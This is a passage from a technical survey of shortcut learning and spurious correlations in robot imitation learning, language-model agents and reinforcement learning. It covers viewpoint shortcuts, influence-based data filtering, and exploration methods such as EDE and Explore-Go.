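Xing and colleagues model this with a task-relevant factor u, such as the instruction, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera viewpoint. They consider two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of u or v. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent. The correlation in the combined data is measured by the normalised mutual information,

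Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value.

The viewpoint reveals which of the two sub-datasets an episode came from, which is worth 1 bit, and says nothing more about the task. So I(u, v) = 1. Specifying the task takes 1 bit for the sub-dataset plus the average entropy within the sub-datasets, so H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and the same holds for v. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and

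Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

| C | Example: contents of each sub-dataset, all equally common | Ī |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 task, 1 viewpoint | 1 |
| 4 | 2 tasks, 2 viewpoints | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 tasks, 4 viewpoints | 0.33 |

The four training contexts of the coloured grid are like the first row, with four sub-datasets instead of two. Each sub-dataset has one colour and one starting arm, so Ī is 1.

The viewpoint provides 1 bit of information about the task in every row. The values in the last column fall because the policy needs more additional information to identify the task. With four tasks in each sub-dataset, specifying the task takes 3 bits, so the policy has to get the other 2 from the instruction or the scene. It could still use the viewpoint to narrow down the options.

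C also does not distinguish variety in tasks from variety in viewpoints. One task and 16 viewpoints in each sub-dataset would give the same C = 8 and Ī = 0.33, but the viewpoint would still determine the task completely. So even when Ī is low, a shortcut may never produce an error in training.

For sub-datasets that share some values, Xing and colleagues give an upper bound,

Ī(u, v) ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

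where K adds up the probabilities that the two sub-datasets assign to shared tasks and shared viewpoints. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. The proof works if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, a condition the paper does not state. Without it, the bound can fail. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, but one uses the first task 90% of the time and the first viewpoint 90% of the time, while the other favours the second task and viewpoint to the same degree. Then K = 4 and the bound is 0, but the actual value of Ī is 0.32. To remove the correlation, sub-datasets need to share tasks and viewpoints in similar proportions.

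### Camera angles in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In all ten tasks they used, the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl started in a different place in each task, and the instruction named that place.

Each training set combined two sub-datasets. One showed the bowl in positions from set A, filmed only from viewpoints in range A, and the other showed it in positions from set B, filmed only from viewpoints in range B. The test swapped these pairings, much like the swapped-colour test proposed earlier for the coloured grid. Each task had 200 demonstrations, made by rendering 50 recordings from four random viewpoints each.

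The researchers trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0, a larger one from the company Physical Intelligence, already pretrained on a large amount of robot data. They measured each policy's success rate and how much it relied on the shortcut. To measure this reliance, reviewers watched every test run and scored it 1 if the robot clearly performed the task associated with the viewpoint, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous.

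Widening each range of viewpoints or moving the two ranges closer together made all three policies rely less on the shortcut. More bowl positions helped the two policies that received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy. The shortcut usually faded before the success rate rose above zero, so a policy with a success rate of zero is not necessarily following the viewpoint.

Wider viewpoint ranges may have helped mainly because they brought the training viewpoints closer to the test ones, rather than through any effect on mutual information. The test viewpoints stayed fixed while the training ranges grew around fixed centres.

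In another experiment by Xing and colleagues, MiniVLA could complete some of the swapped tasks after training with two viewpoints, but none after training with ten viewpoints when each task had its own. If ten equally common tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints, the viewpoint provides 1 of the 3.32 bits needed to specify the task, compared with all 3.32 when each task has its own viewpoint.

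Background can also become correlated with the task by accident. In one sub-dataset of Open X-Embodiment, from a Berkeley laboratory, people moving around changed the background over time, and these changes coincided with changes of task. In another, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it created no shortcut.

### A third object seen from both cameras

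Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two tasks with a real robot arm. The robot put a tissue bag on a plate in 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, and a snack bag on the plate in 20 filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time, so the policy could use either the instruction or the viewpoint to choose the correct one. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition.

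| Training data | Reliance on the shortcut | Success in new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object came with a new instruction, to put paper in a basket. Because both sub-datasets included this task, the viewpoint no longer determined what the robot should do. If each viewpoint's demonstrations were split equally between the new task and its original one, the information the viewpoint gave about the task would have fallen from 1 bit to 0.5.

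For the synthetic images, an image-generation model called ZeroNVS redrew each frame as the other camera would have seen it, which gave the policy artificial examples of the pairings it would face in the test. The demonstrations with the third object gave it no such examples. The policy still never saw the snack bag task from the left camera or the tissue bag task from the right, so its success in those pairings is better evidence that breaking a correlation in one part of the data can change what a policy relies on elsewhere.

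The experiment was small, and both remedies also added training data. A control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original pairings would show how much of the improvement came from simply having more data.

### The same demonstrations, different models

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found that different models trained on the same demonstrations do not all fail in the same way, so the data alone does not determine whether a policy learns a shortcut. They repeated the LIBERO viewpoint experiment with seven models, using two tasks and three sizes of viewpoint difference. They counted a run as a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl position when it first closed.

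SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0, showed no shortcut behaviour. Replacing its pretrained vision-language component generally made it perform worse. Its tendency to take the shortcut was strongest with PaliGemma, the component π0 uses. Another replacement, Qwen2.5-VL, had the best average score on standard benchmarks but produced a policy with a high shortcut rate.

To find where the shortcut entered, Gerigk and colleagues blocked each input in turn from reaching the part of the network that represents the action. In the early layers, visual information shifted this representation towards the task associated with the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In models prone to the shortcut, the instruction's effect was weak or even in the wrong direction.

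Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, adds a second network that is trained alongside the policy to identify the task from the visual features. The vision part of the policy learns to make this difficult. As a result, its features keep shifting, making them a less reliable guide to the task than the instruction. They report that this often eliminated the shortcut, in simulation and on real robots.

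But a policy that pays more attention to the instruction can learn new shortcuts from it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested policies on new combinations of colour and position. One model, GR00T-N1.6, always went for the right object when the instruction named a position (top or bottom), but only 5% of the time when it named a colour, where guessing would have given 50%. The model had apparently learned to move down whenever the instruction contained "red", wherever the red object was.

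### A bookshelf with two backgrounds

The closest physical counterpart to the background-colour problem comes from Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*. A robot arm had to take a book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, the robot could pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, the robot had to use a vertical pulling motion so that the upper book did not fall. The 120 demonstrations contained equal numbers of each motion, but the background varied:

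| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

Whether the upper book is present always determines the right motion, so it provides 1 bit of information. The background provides about 0.46 bits. A policy that always pulled horizontally against a white background would match 75% of the demonstrations with that background.

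The researchers tested a policy trained on a random 90% of these demonstrations. They kept the background white but slightly varied the number and position of the other books on the shelves. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 runs. It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, making that book fall.

In the coloured grid, colour and position predicted the action equally well. Here the policy seems to have relied on the background even though the upper book predicted the action better. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks can rely on a large, easily detected feature over a more predictive one.

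#### Tracing a failure back to demonstrations

CUPID is a method for finding the demonstrations responsible for such failures. Removing each one in turn and retraining would be slow, so it uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example from a policy that has already been trained. Agia and colleagues ran their policy 25 times and gave each run a return of 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action a′ taken in state s′ during these runs, and every demonstrated action a in state s, they then estimated

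influence = −∇ log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ M⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ℓ is the training loss on the demonstrated action, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Counting the demonstrated action slightly more in training would shift the network's weights in the direction −M⁻¹∇ℓ. The dot product of this direction with the gradient of log π gives how much the shift would raise or lower the log-probability of a′.

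A demonstration's score combines these influences over all its steps, adding those on successful runs and subtracting those on failed runs. Suppose giving a demonstration more weight would raise the log-probability of the actions in a successful run by 0.1 and in a failed run by 0.3. Averaged over these two runs, its score is (0.1 − 0.3)/2 = −0.1, so removing the demonstration should help.

The demonstrations that caused the failures were horizontal pulls on a white background. After CUPID filtered out half of the data, a newly trained policy succeeded in 84% of runs. The improvement can't be due to more data, since the new policy was trained on half as much.

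Demo-SCORE, an earlier method, looks for differences between the states in successful and failed runs. On the bookshelf, it appeared to attribute the failures to the upper book, which was present in them, rather than to the background. Discarding demonstrations on that basis removes vertical pulls and strengthens the misleading correlation.

CUPID needs data that already includes some demonstrations that break the spurious correlation. It could rebalance the bookshelf dataset because 20 demonstrations showed a vertical pull on white. In the coloured grid, every optimal trajectory fits the colour rule, so removing some of them would leave the correlation perfect. The method also needs test runs in which the shortcut fails, and someone has to decide how many demonstrations to remove. Because it scores demonstrations one at a time, it ignores interactions between them.

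### Correcting a policy while it runs

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, leave both the data and the trained network unchanged. Their method calculates the policy's action probabilities twice at each step, once for the camera image o and once for an edited image ô from which the target object has been erased. It then combines the two:

π*(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × (π(a | o) / π(a | ô))^α

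The instruction is the same whether or not the object is visible. The correction raises the probability of actions that become more likely when the object is visible, and lowers the probability of actions the policy would favour anyway. α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives the original policy.

Suppose a policy gives a shortcut action a probability of 0.6 and the correct action 0.4. With the object erased, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. For α = 1, the new scores are 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45 and 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.8, which rescale to give the correct action a probability of 0.64. For α = 0.2, the shortcut action is still more likely, at 0.55.

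To erase the object, a person or a detection program marks it in the first image, another program tracks it through later images, and another fills in the background. Some policies generate actions without giving their probabilities. For these, Wu and colleagues sample 24 actions and estimate the probabilities from how closely the actions cluster.

They tested three policies on nine simulated tasks, with 300 trials per task. These are the average success rates with automatic object detection:

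| Policy | Original | With contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Octo | 13.8% | 17.9% |
| π0 | 63.9% | 69.6% |

The gains were uneven, and Octo's success rate at closing a drawer, for instance, fell from 31% to 21%. On six tasks with a real robot arm, the method increased π0's success rate by an average of 108%, but the robot took 24% longer. Relative gains can exaggerate small changes. In the cube-stacking task, the success rate doubled from one success in 20 trials to two.

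The method also helped when the brightness, the table's texture or the surrounding objects changed, which is more direct evidence that it reduces reliance on irrelevant features. The gains on the standard tasks could partly have another cause, since emphasising the target object might also help a policy that was imprecise but had learned no shortcut.

Contrastive decoding can only amplify a policy's existing response to the object. If a policy for the coloured grid used only the background colour, erasing the agent's pixel would not change the policy's action probabilities. The ratio in the formula would then be 1 for every action, and the policy would make the same mistakes as without contrastive decoding.

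### Language-model agents trained on recorded trajectories

Developers also train language-model agents on demonstrations. A stronger model carries out tasks by calling actions in text, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the recorded trajectories, which developers may first filter. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested whether such agents depend on the names of the actions. They replaced the names with synonyms or meaningless symbols but kept the tasks and each action's effect and written description.

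In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the model Qwen3-8B had these success rates:

| | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on trajectories | 46% | 47% | 52% |
| After training on trajectories | 51% | 36.5% | 37.5% |

Training improved the score with the original names and lowered it with new ones. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the score of another trained agent, AgentLM-14B, fell from 61.2 to 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols. Part of the drop with symbols may have occurred because they make the interface harder to use. The score of GPT-5-mini, which had not trained on these trajectories, also fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols, but it was still 34.2 with synonyms.

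In the recorded trajectories, each action always has the same name, so an agent can succeed by repeating familiar names without reading the descriptions. Similarly, a policy can rely on colour when colour and position always occur together. But unlike a background, an action's name is relevant to the task, since the agent must use it to call the action. Gu and colleagues also did not restrict their study to successful trajectories.

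A cleaner test would add an irrelevant cue to some of the training tasks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) with agents trained by reinforcement learning. They attached a tag that suggested searching, such as a made-up web-index reference, to factual questions, for which web search was useful. The tag itself was irrelevant to whether a search was needed. When they later attached it to maths problems, the agents made unnecessary searches up to 39.2 percentage points more often than without it. When the tags on the factual questions in training suggested programming instead, they raised searches by at most 3.5 points. Repeating the experiment with agents fine-tuned only on successful trajectories would show whether imitation also produces the effect.

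## Adding states off the solution path

A developer who trains a policy on demonstrations has to record or synthesise the examples that break a correlation, but a reinforcement learning agent can collect some of them itself by leaving the solution path. In the coloured grid, an agent that walks round the ring from the northern arm to the eastern arm only delays its reward, and it reaches a blue state where "down" is the wrong action.

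### What the extra states cost a colour rule

Suppose a share p of the training states comes evenly from all 32 reachable states, and the rest comes evenly from the eight states on the optimal trajectories. The best rule that uses only colour still gives each background its original action, such as "down" on blue. It is always right on the optimal trajectories and right a quarter of the time across all reachable states, so its overall accuracy is

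(1 − p) × 1 + p × 1/4 = 1 − 3p/4

A rule that uses position is right every time, whatever the value of p.

In the description-length account of Marty and colleagues, a simple but imperfect rule costs extra bits for every example. The last column below applies this to the grid, assuming as before that the position rule takes 300 bits more to describe than the colour rule:

| p | Colour rule correct | Position rule correct | Examples needed before position gives the shorter description |
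|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Never |
| 0.01 | 99.25% | 100% | About 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 100% | About 350 |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 150 |

Even 1% of off-path data is enough in principle to remove the colour shortcut, but gradient descent may take a long time to do so. Suppose that in the earlier linear model, with position u and colour v, colour is unrelated to the target in a share p of the examples. For any p above zero, the only solution without errors gives colour a weight of 0. Training still begins by raising that weight, because the first gradient for colour only changes from −6 to −6(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight peaks after about 20 steps and takes about 700 steps to fall to 1% of its peak. With p = 0.01, the fall takes nearly 13,000 steps. An agent that stops exploring early may therefore run out of corrective examples before it has unlearned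 the shortcut.

### Reachable test contexts

How the extra states can help depends on whether the test context is reachable. If it is, they teach the agent what it will need to know for the test.

Weltevrede and colleagues showed in 2023 that a policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal in every reachable test context, even if it is only a lookup table. In a large environment, a network may not learn the optimal action in every reachable state, and the benefit then depends on which states it gets wrong. In the seven-square maze, a policy that is wrong only in square 6 fails from one starting square, while a policy that is wrong only in square 5 fails from two, because the route from square 6 passes through square 5.

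Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect with a lookup table on a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent always started in the top left corner and had to reach the top right. The goal gave a reward of 2, and every other step gave −0.04. In the test, the agent started in the bottom left corner.

They compared two ways of exploring, both with Q-learning. One was ε-greedy. The other, UCB (upper confidence bound), takes the action with the highest value of

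Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The best setting was c = 45. After 10,000 steps, an action that the agent has tried 100 times then has a bonus of 13.7, far more than the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent mostly takes whichever action it has tried least.

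Both methods soon performed optimally from the training start. Across 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, UCB also found the optimal policy from the test start almost every time. The ε-greedy agents did much worse from there and varied more, even at their best setting, ε = 0.9. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a 7 × 7 grid where wind sometimes blew the agent off course, but only in the test. The wind acted much like the ice in the Frozen T-Maze.

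They explain the difference with a theoretical result by Li and colleagues. The number of steps Q-learning needs to estimate every value accurately is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits the rarest state-action pair. Random moves from the top left corner rarely reach the bottom of the grid, whereas UCB favours actions the agent has rarely tried.

Two methods that learn from whole trajectories, a policy gradient method and Sarsa(λ), also beat ε-greedy Q-learning despite exploring in simple ways, though both did worse than UCB. Jiang and colleagues suggest that they beat Q-learning because one successful trajectory immediately informs the estimates for every state along it. One-step Q-learning passes that information back one state at a time.

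The ε-greedy agent fails in the bottom row because it hasn't learned the table entries for those squares properly. No shortcut feature is involved, since with a table, what the agent learns in the top row cannot mislead it in the bottom row.

### From a table to EDE

A neural network can lack knowledge and rely on a shortcut at the same time. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of BigFish, a Procgen game in which the agent's fish eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. In their training level, swimming up leads quickly to a small fish. On that path, "swim up" and "avoid the big fish" produce the same behaviour. In the test level, swimming up leads into a big fish. An agent that had run into big fish from several directions in training would more likely have learned to avoid them.

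Counting visits is impractical in such games because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble), which explores where its value estimates are uncertain. It has five output heads on top of a shared network. For each action, each head predicts 200 quantiles, which together describe the range of returns the agent might get.

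EDE separates two kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement between the heads about the same quantile indicates a lack of data, which exploration can fix. A wide spread between the quantiles indicates that the outcome itself varies, for example because the agent cannot tell which level it is in.

Suppose there are only two heads, each predicting two quantiles. If both heads predict returns of 0 and 1, the variance between heads is 0 and the variance between quantiles is 0.25, so there is no reason to explore. If one head predicts 0.2 for both quantiles and the other predicts 0.8 for both, the variance between heads is 0.09 and the variance between quantiles is 0. More data would then help, so EDE adds a bonus for the action.

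On Procgen, 64 copies of the agent collected data in parallel, each with a different weight on this bonus, from about 0.5 to 18. Some copies therefore kept exploring strongly until the end of training, which counteracts the narrowing of the data.

EDE's median score on the test levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the version of DQN it builds on. The results varied greatly between games, as these average scores from five runs show:

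| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | EDE, training | EDE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In Miner, EDE hardly learned the training levels. In Heist, it learned them as well as PPO did but scored lower on the test. Jiang and colleagues had tuned EDE's settings only on BigFish, which may have contributed to the uneven results.

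In BigFish, which looks like the clearest success, the gap between training and test scores is about 5.5 points for both algorithms, so EDE improved about as much on the training levels as on new ones. Exploration may have helped it solve the training levels, and the test score may have risen as a result. Jiang and colleagues also consider this explanation. They compared seven earlier algorithms and found that in many Procgen games, those with higher training scores also had higher test scores. They point out that both explanations could be true.

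The same problem affects the second benchmark, Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Adding EDE's exploration to an existing algorithm, Rainbow, raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. Since Crafter has no fixed set of training worlds, this result shows faster learning across many worlds but cannot show a smaller generalisation gap.

EDE was the first value-based method to reach the state of the art on both benchmarks, as of 2023. Weltevrede and colleagues later tested one of its components, the varied exploration weights, in Four Rooms. Agents with this component explored more of the environment than agents trained with Explore-Go but generalised less well, apparently because their value estimates were less accurate.

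### The same situation in another colour

On a white background, the agent can't rely on what it has memorised. Even so, Jiang et al. and Weltevrede et al. both found in 2023 that exploring the training contexts improved performance in unreachable contexts. In June 2024, Weltevrede et al. noted that neither paper contained an intuitive explanation for this, and proposed that the extra states act as implicit data augmentation.

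In data augmentation, a developer makes altered copies of the training images, for instance by cropping or recolouring them, and keeps the original labels. Copying each of the eight states on the coloured grid's optimal trajectories in the three other background colours would produce 8 × 4 = 32 images, which are exactly the 32 reachable states. An agent that explores the whole grid therefore sees the same images that a developer would create by recolouring. For example, it sees the two squares of the northern arm on all four backgrounds, and the right action is "down" every time.

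To recolour training images, the developer has to know in advance that colour does not affect the right action. Exploration doesn't require this knowledge, because the environment produces the copies. However, a recoloured image keeps the original's label, while an exploring agent has to work out the right action for each new state and may get it wrong.

Weltevrede and colleagues say that adding states off the solution path removes the correlation between colour and action and gives the policy a reason to become invariant to colour, meaning that it responds the same way whatever the background. Invariance is the stronger property, because a network could memorise all 32 images separately and learn nothing about white backgrounds, even though colour alone no longer predicted the action. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on every reachable state may still generalise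 wrongly.

Exploration also cannot vary a feature that is the same in every training context. The goal is dark green in all four contexts of the grid, so more exploration would not teach the policy to look for a goal of another colour. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes a method that, for small changes in context, overcomes this limit. It uses a linear approximation of how the rewards and transitions depend on the context to generate data for nearby contexts that the agent never trained in.

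Most environments will not produce such neat copies. Weltevrede and colleagues expect a benefit anyway, because data augmentation often improves generalisation even when the altered images look unrealistic, as with random crops or random convolutions. This argument by analogy is weaker than the one for the grid, where we can list all the copies.

### Varying exploration while training return stays the same

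The evidence from EDE was hard to interpret because exploration also improved the training scores. The 2023 study by Weltevrede and colleagues largely avoids this problem, because longer exploration hardly changed the training return of their DQN agents in the four-room grid. They compared five exploration schedules. By the end of training, random actions made up about 6% of the actions in the buffer under the shortest schedule and about 50% under the longest.

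They then tested the agents on two sets of 40 new starting states. For the reachable set, they took each training start and changed only the agent's location and direction. For the unreachable set, they also moved the doorways between the rooms to create a layout absent from training. The pairs of tests therefore differed only in layout.

Agents that explored for longer did better from both reachable and unreachable starts. The results are averages over 100 seeds per schedule, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. As the guarantee would suggest, the agents that did better from reachable starts also behaved optimally in a larger fraction of the reachable states. The gain from unreachable starts needs another explanation. The extra states may have acted as data augmentation, making the agents less likely to rely on the doorway layout, a spurious feature like the background colour. Weltevrede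 and colleagues did not check whether the less exploratory agents had relied on the layout.

A second experiment changed how the agent sampled its stored data. An ordinary buffer gives every recorded step the same chance of being sampled, so most samples come from the solution paths once the agent usually follows them. Weltevrede and colleagues compared this with a buffer that gave every distinct state-action pair the same chance. Both agents trained for a million steps and used the longest exploration schedule, with ε falling over 500,000 steps.

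With the ordinary buffer, test performance began to decline after 500,000 steps, when exploration had almost stopped and the share of varied data was shrinking. The agent with the uniform buffer kept improving and ended up better on both test sets, but slightly worse in training. The experiment suggests that an agent must both collect unusual states and keep training on them often, so that p in the earlier calculation stays high.

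### Better representations, or something else?

Jiang and colleagues argued that the benefit of exploration goes "beyond representation learning", since it appears even in tabular learning, which has no internal representation to improve. Weltevrede and colleagues tested whether the benefit also went beyond representation learning in their networks.

They took agents trained on the shortest and longest exploration schedules and froze each network's convolutional layers, which process the image, and its first fully connected layer. They replaced the remaining layers with a single new linear layer and trained it on narrow data from agents that already solved the training tasks. This data covered mainly solution paths, whichever schedule the frozen layers came from.

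The rebuilt networks quickly recovered their original training performance, and they recovered their original test performance too. Those with frozen layers from the more exploratory agents therefore generalised better again, to both reachable and unreachable starts. When the researchers froze only the convolutional layers and retrained the first fully connected layer, the networks did not recover as quickly. The advantage therefore seems to lie in what that layer had learned from the more varied data.

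Weltevrede and colleagues concluded that the effect came mainly from representation learning, in apparent contrast to Jiang and colleagues. But the representation in the frozen layer may consist of features that are useful in any layout, or of the right answers for the particular states on which the agent had trained. If it consists of stored answers, a linear layer could recover them from narrow data, and the network would do well on reachable starts much as a lookup table would. Stored answers help less in a new layout, so the result on unreachable starts is better evidence for general features.

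Distinguishing reachable from unreachable contexts resolves much of the disagreement. The agent in Jiang and colleagues' table could have reached its test start during training, so their example shows that exploration can help in a reachable context without representation learning. For unreachable contexts, they argue that a network may represent a new state much like an explored one, so knowing how to act in the explored state helps, but this still depends on the network's representations. Weltevrede and colleagues reply that training on more states can itself encourage such representations, and they now attribute the benefit in unreachable contexts "in part" to representation learning.

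More recent work suggests that the benefit does not depend on exploring while learning from rewards. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained new networks to copy a finished policy and found that the copies generalised better when they trained on a wider range of states. The copies did not have to discover the right actions, so the wider range of states must have helped in some way other than making those actions easier to find.

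## Getting the off-path targets right: the Explore-Go method

A network that copies a finished policy gets its targets from that policy, but an exploring agent has to estimate its own, and its estimates are least reliable in the states it rarely visits. In *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) argue that the extra states reached by exploring can break one spurious correlation while the wrong targets for those states create others.

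### How exploration produces wrong targets

The seven-square maze shows where the errors come from. Suppose a DQN agent has only gone right, along the top row, and its network has learned that going right is worth up to 1. The agent has never tried going right in square 5, where a wall blocks the way, but the network still has to output a value for that action, and it outputs 1.

A random move now takes the agent down from square 3 to square 5. DQN computes the target for this move from the network's highest estimate for square 5, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The correct target is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because the goal is three moves away from square 5. Going right from square 3 is also worth 0.9, so the network learns to rate the detour as highly as the solution path.

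If the agent acted on its mistaken estimate, it would push against the wall, receive nothing, and lower the estimate by a tenth with each attempt until another action had a higher estimate. But an exploring agent often picks actions that its policy would not. If it moves down to square 6 instead, the estimate for going right stays at 1.

Errors also spread backwards, since each target depends on the estimate for the next state. Weltevrede and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 in Four Rooms, so an error can still have 90% of its original size ten moves back, provided the wrong estimate is the highest one at every step.

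### What wrong targets do to the colour rule

In the coloured grid, 24 of the 32 reachable states lie off the optimal trajectories. Suppose a network trains on all 32, with the right action as the target for the eight states on the trajectories, but for only some of the other 24. If the wrong targets are spread evenly over the three wrong actions, the two simple rules match the training targets this often:

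| Off-path targets that are correct | Colour rule matches | Position rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 75% | 31% | 81% |
| 50% | 38% | 63% |
| 25% (random guessing) | 44% | 44% |

Even random targets break the perfect match between colour and action, but they give the network no reason to prefer position, and neither colour nor position alone fits the data. To fit a wrong target, the network has to learn an exception, such as "at the northern end go down, except on green". Weltevrede and colleagues describe such exceptions as new spurious correlations between the target and a combination of colour and position. A network that has learned them treats colour as relevant, although the extra states were meant to make it ignore colour.

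In October 2024, Weltevrede and colleagues expected even a small number of wrong targets to be harmful, and thought they could make generalisation drastically worse. The outcome was milder in their later Four Rooms experiment, where they added a small fraction of random transitions, each a single step within a training context, to a DQN agent's replay buffer. Over 20 seeds, the training return hardly changed and the return in unreachable contexts rose slightly, but the value error also rose.

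They could measure this error because Four Rooms is small enough to list every reachable state and calculate its true optimal value. The value error is the gap between that value and the network's highest estimate for the state, averaged over all reachable states in the training contexts. The estimates got worse on average even though the agent trained on more of these states.

The charts plot the error on a logarithmic scale marked at 0.01 and 0.1. Although the largest possible value is 1, an error of a few hundredths is large enough to hide the difference between the best action and a useless one, unless it affects all the actions equally. For example, a state ten moves from the goal has a value of 0.914, and wasting one move there reduces the return to 0.904.

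In this case, the benefit of the extra states slightly outweighed the harm from their inaccurate targets. Weltevrede and colleagues concluded that an agent might do even better if it trained on the same states with accurate targets.

### The algorithm

Explore-Go changes how the agent collects its training data and leaves the learning algorithm alone. Each training episode goes as follows:

1. Draw a whole number k at random between 0 and a fixed maximum K.
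2. Take k steps with a pure exploration policy, which ignores the task's reward and only seeks new states.
3. Leave these k steps out of the agent's training data.
4. Treat the state the agent has reached as the start of the episode. If the agent has a memory, reset it.
5. Let the agent act as it normally would, including any exploration of its own, and train on these steps.

At test time there is no exploration phase.

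In the maze, an exploration phase of three steps might take the agent right, right and down to square 5. The agent then follows its current estimate that going right is best, pushes against the wall, and eventually learns to go up. From there it reaches the goal, and the reward lets it learn the correct value of square 5, which is 0.81. The agent has now practised solving the task from square 5, whereas an ordinary exploring agent might only have passed through it.

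The value of k varies so that the new starting states are spread more evenly. If the phase always lasted 50 steps, the agent would rarely start close to the original starting state.

The name Explore-Go reverses that of an earlier algorithm, Go-Explore (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2019). In Go-Explore, the agent first returns to a promising state it has visited before, without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. The method was designed to find rewards that are hard to reach, and it scored over 43,000 points in the game Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. In Explore-Go, the agent explores first and then solves the task, with the aim of doing better in contexts it has never seen.

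Lan and colleagues' relay-race agents also trained from a wider range of starting states, but the experimenters had to place each robot directly in a stored state. An Explore-Go agent reaches its new starting state through its own actions, so the environment only needs an ordinary reset.

### Why it works with PPO

Because PPO is an on-policy algorithm, it can't learn properly from a batch in which another policy chose half the actions. This rules out many ways of adding varied data, such as filling a replay buffer with random transitions.

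Explore-Go avoids the problem because PPO never trains on the exploration steps. Every action it does train on came from its own policy. The only thing that changes is where episodes begin. If no episode ends during the exploration phase, the new probability of starting in state s is

p̃(s) = 1/(K + 1) × Σ Pr(the agent is in s after k exploration steps)

where the sum runs over k from 0 to K. PPO's data are therefore ordinary on-policy data for a slightly different Markov decision process, with the same moves and rewards but more varied starting states. A policy that is optimal from all of these starting states is also optimal from the original ones, because k is sometimes 0.

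With K = 50, though, k is 0 in only about 2% of episodes. The agent may still pass through the original starting states at other times, but it practises the original task much less than a standard agent does, which could slow its progress on that task.

### Choosing where to explore

Random actions are enough for the exploration phase in the coloured grid. For the main Four Rooms experiments, Weltevrede and colleagues used a bonus that rewards the agent for novelty:

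η(s, a) = 1/√N(s, a) if the agent has not yet taken action a in state s during this episode, and 0 otherwise

N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken the action in that state across all of training. An action it has taken 100 times there earns a bonus of 0.1 the first time it occurs in an episode and nothing after that. So the bonus combines novelty across training with novelty within the episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu) found that these two kinds of bonus succeed in different settings.

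The DQN agent learns two sets of estimates, Q for the task's reward and U for the bonus. It normally takes the action with the highest Q + 0.01 × U, and during the exploration phase it takes the action with the highest U. PPO has no second set of estimates, so Weltevrede and colleagues trained a separate exploration agent alongside it on the steps that the main agent discards.

### Results in Four Rooms

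The agents trained in 200 contexts, which differed in the positions of the doorways, goal and agent, and in the direction the agent faced. The test used 200 unreachable contexts, each with a doorway arrangement that did not occur in training and a newly drawn goal and starting position.

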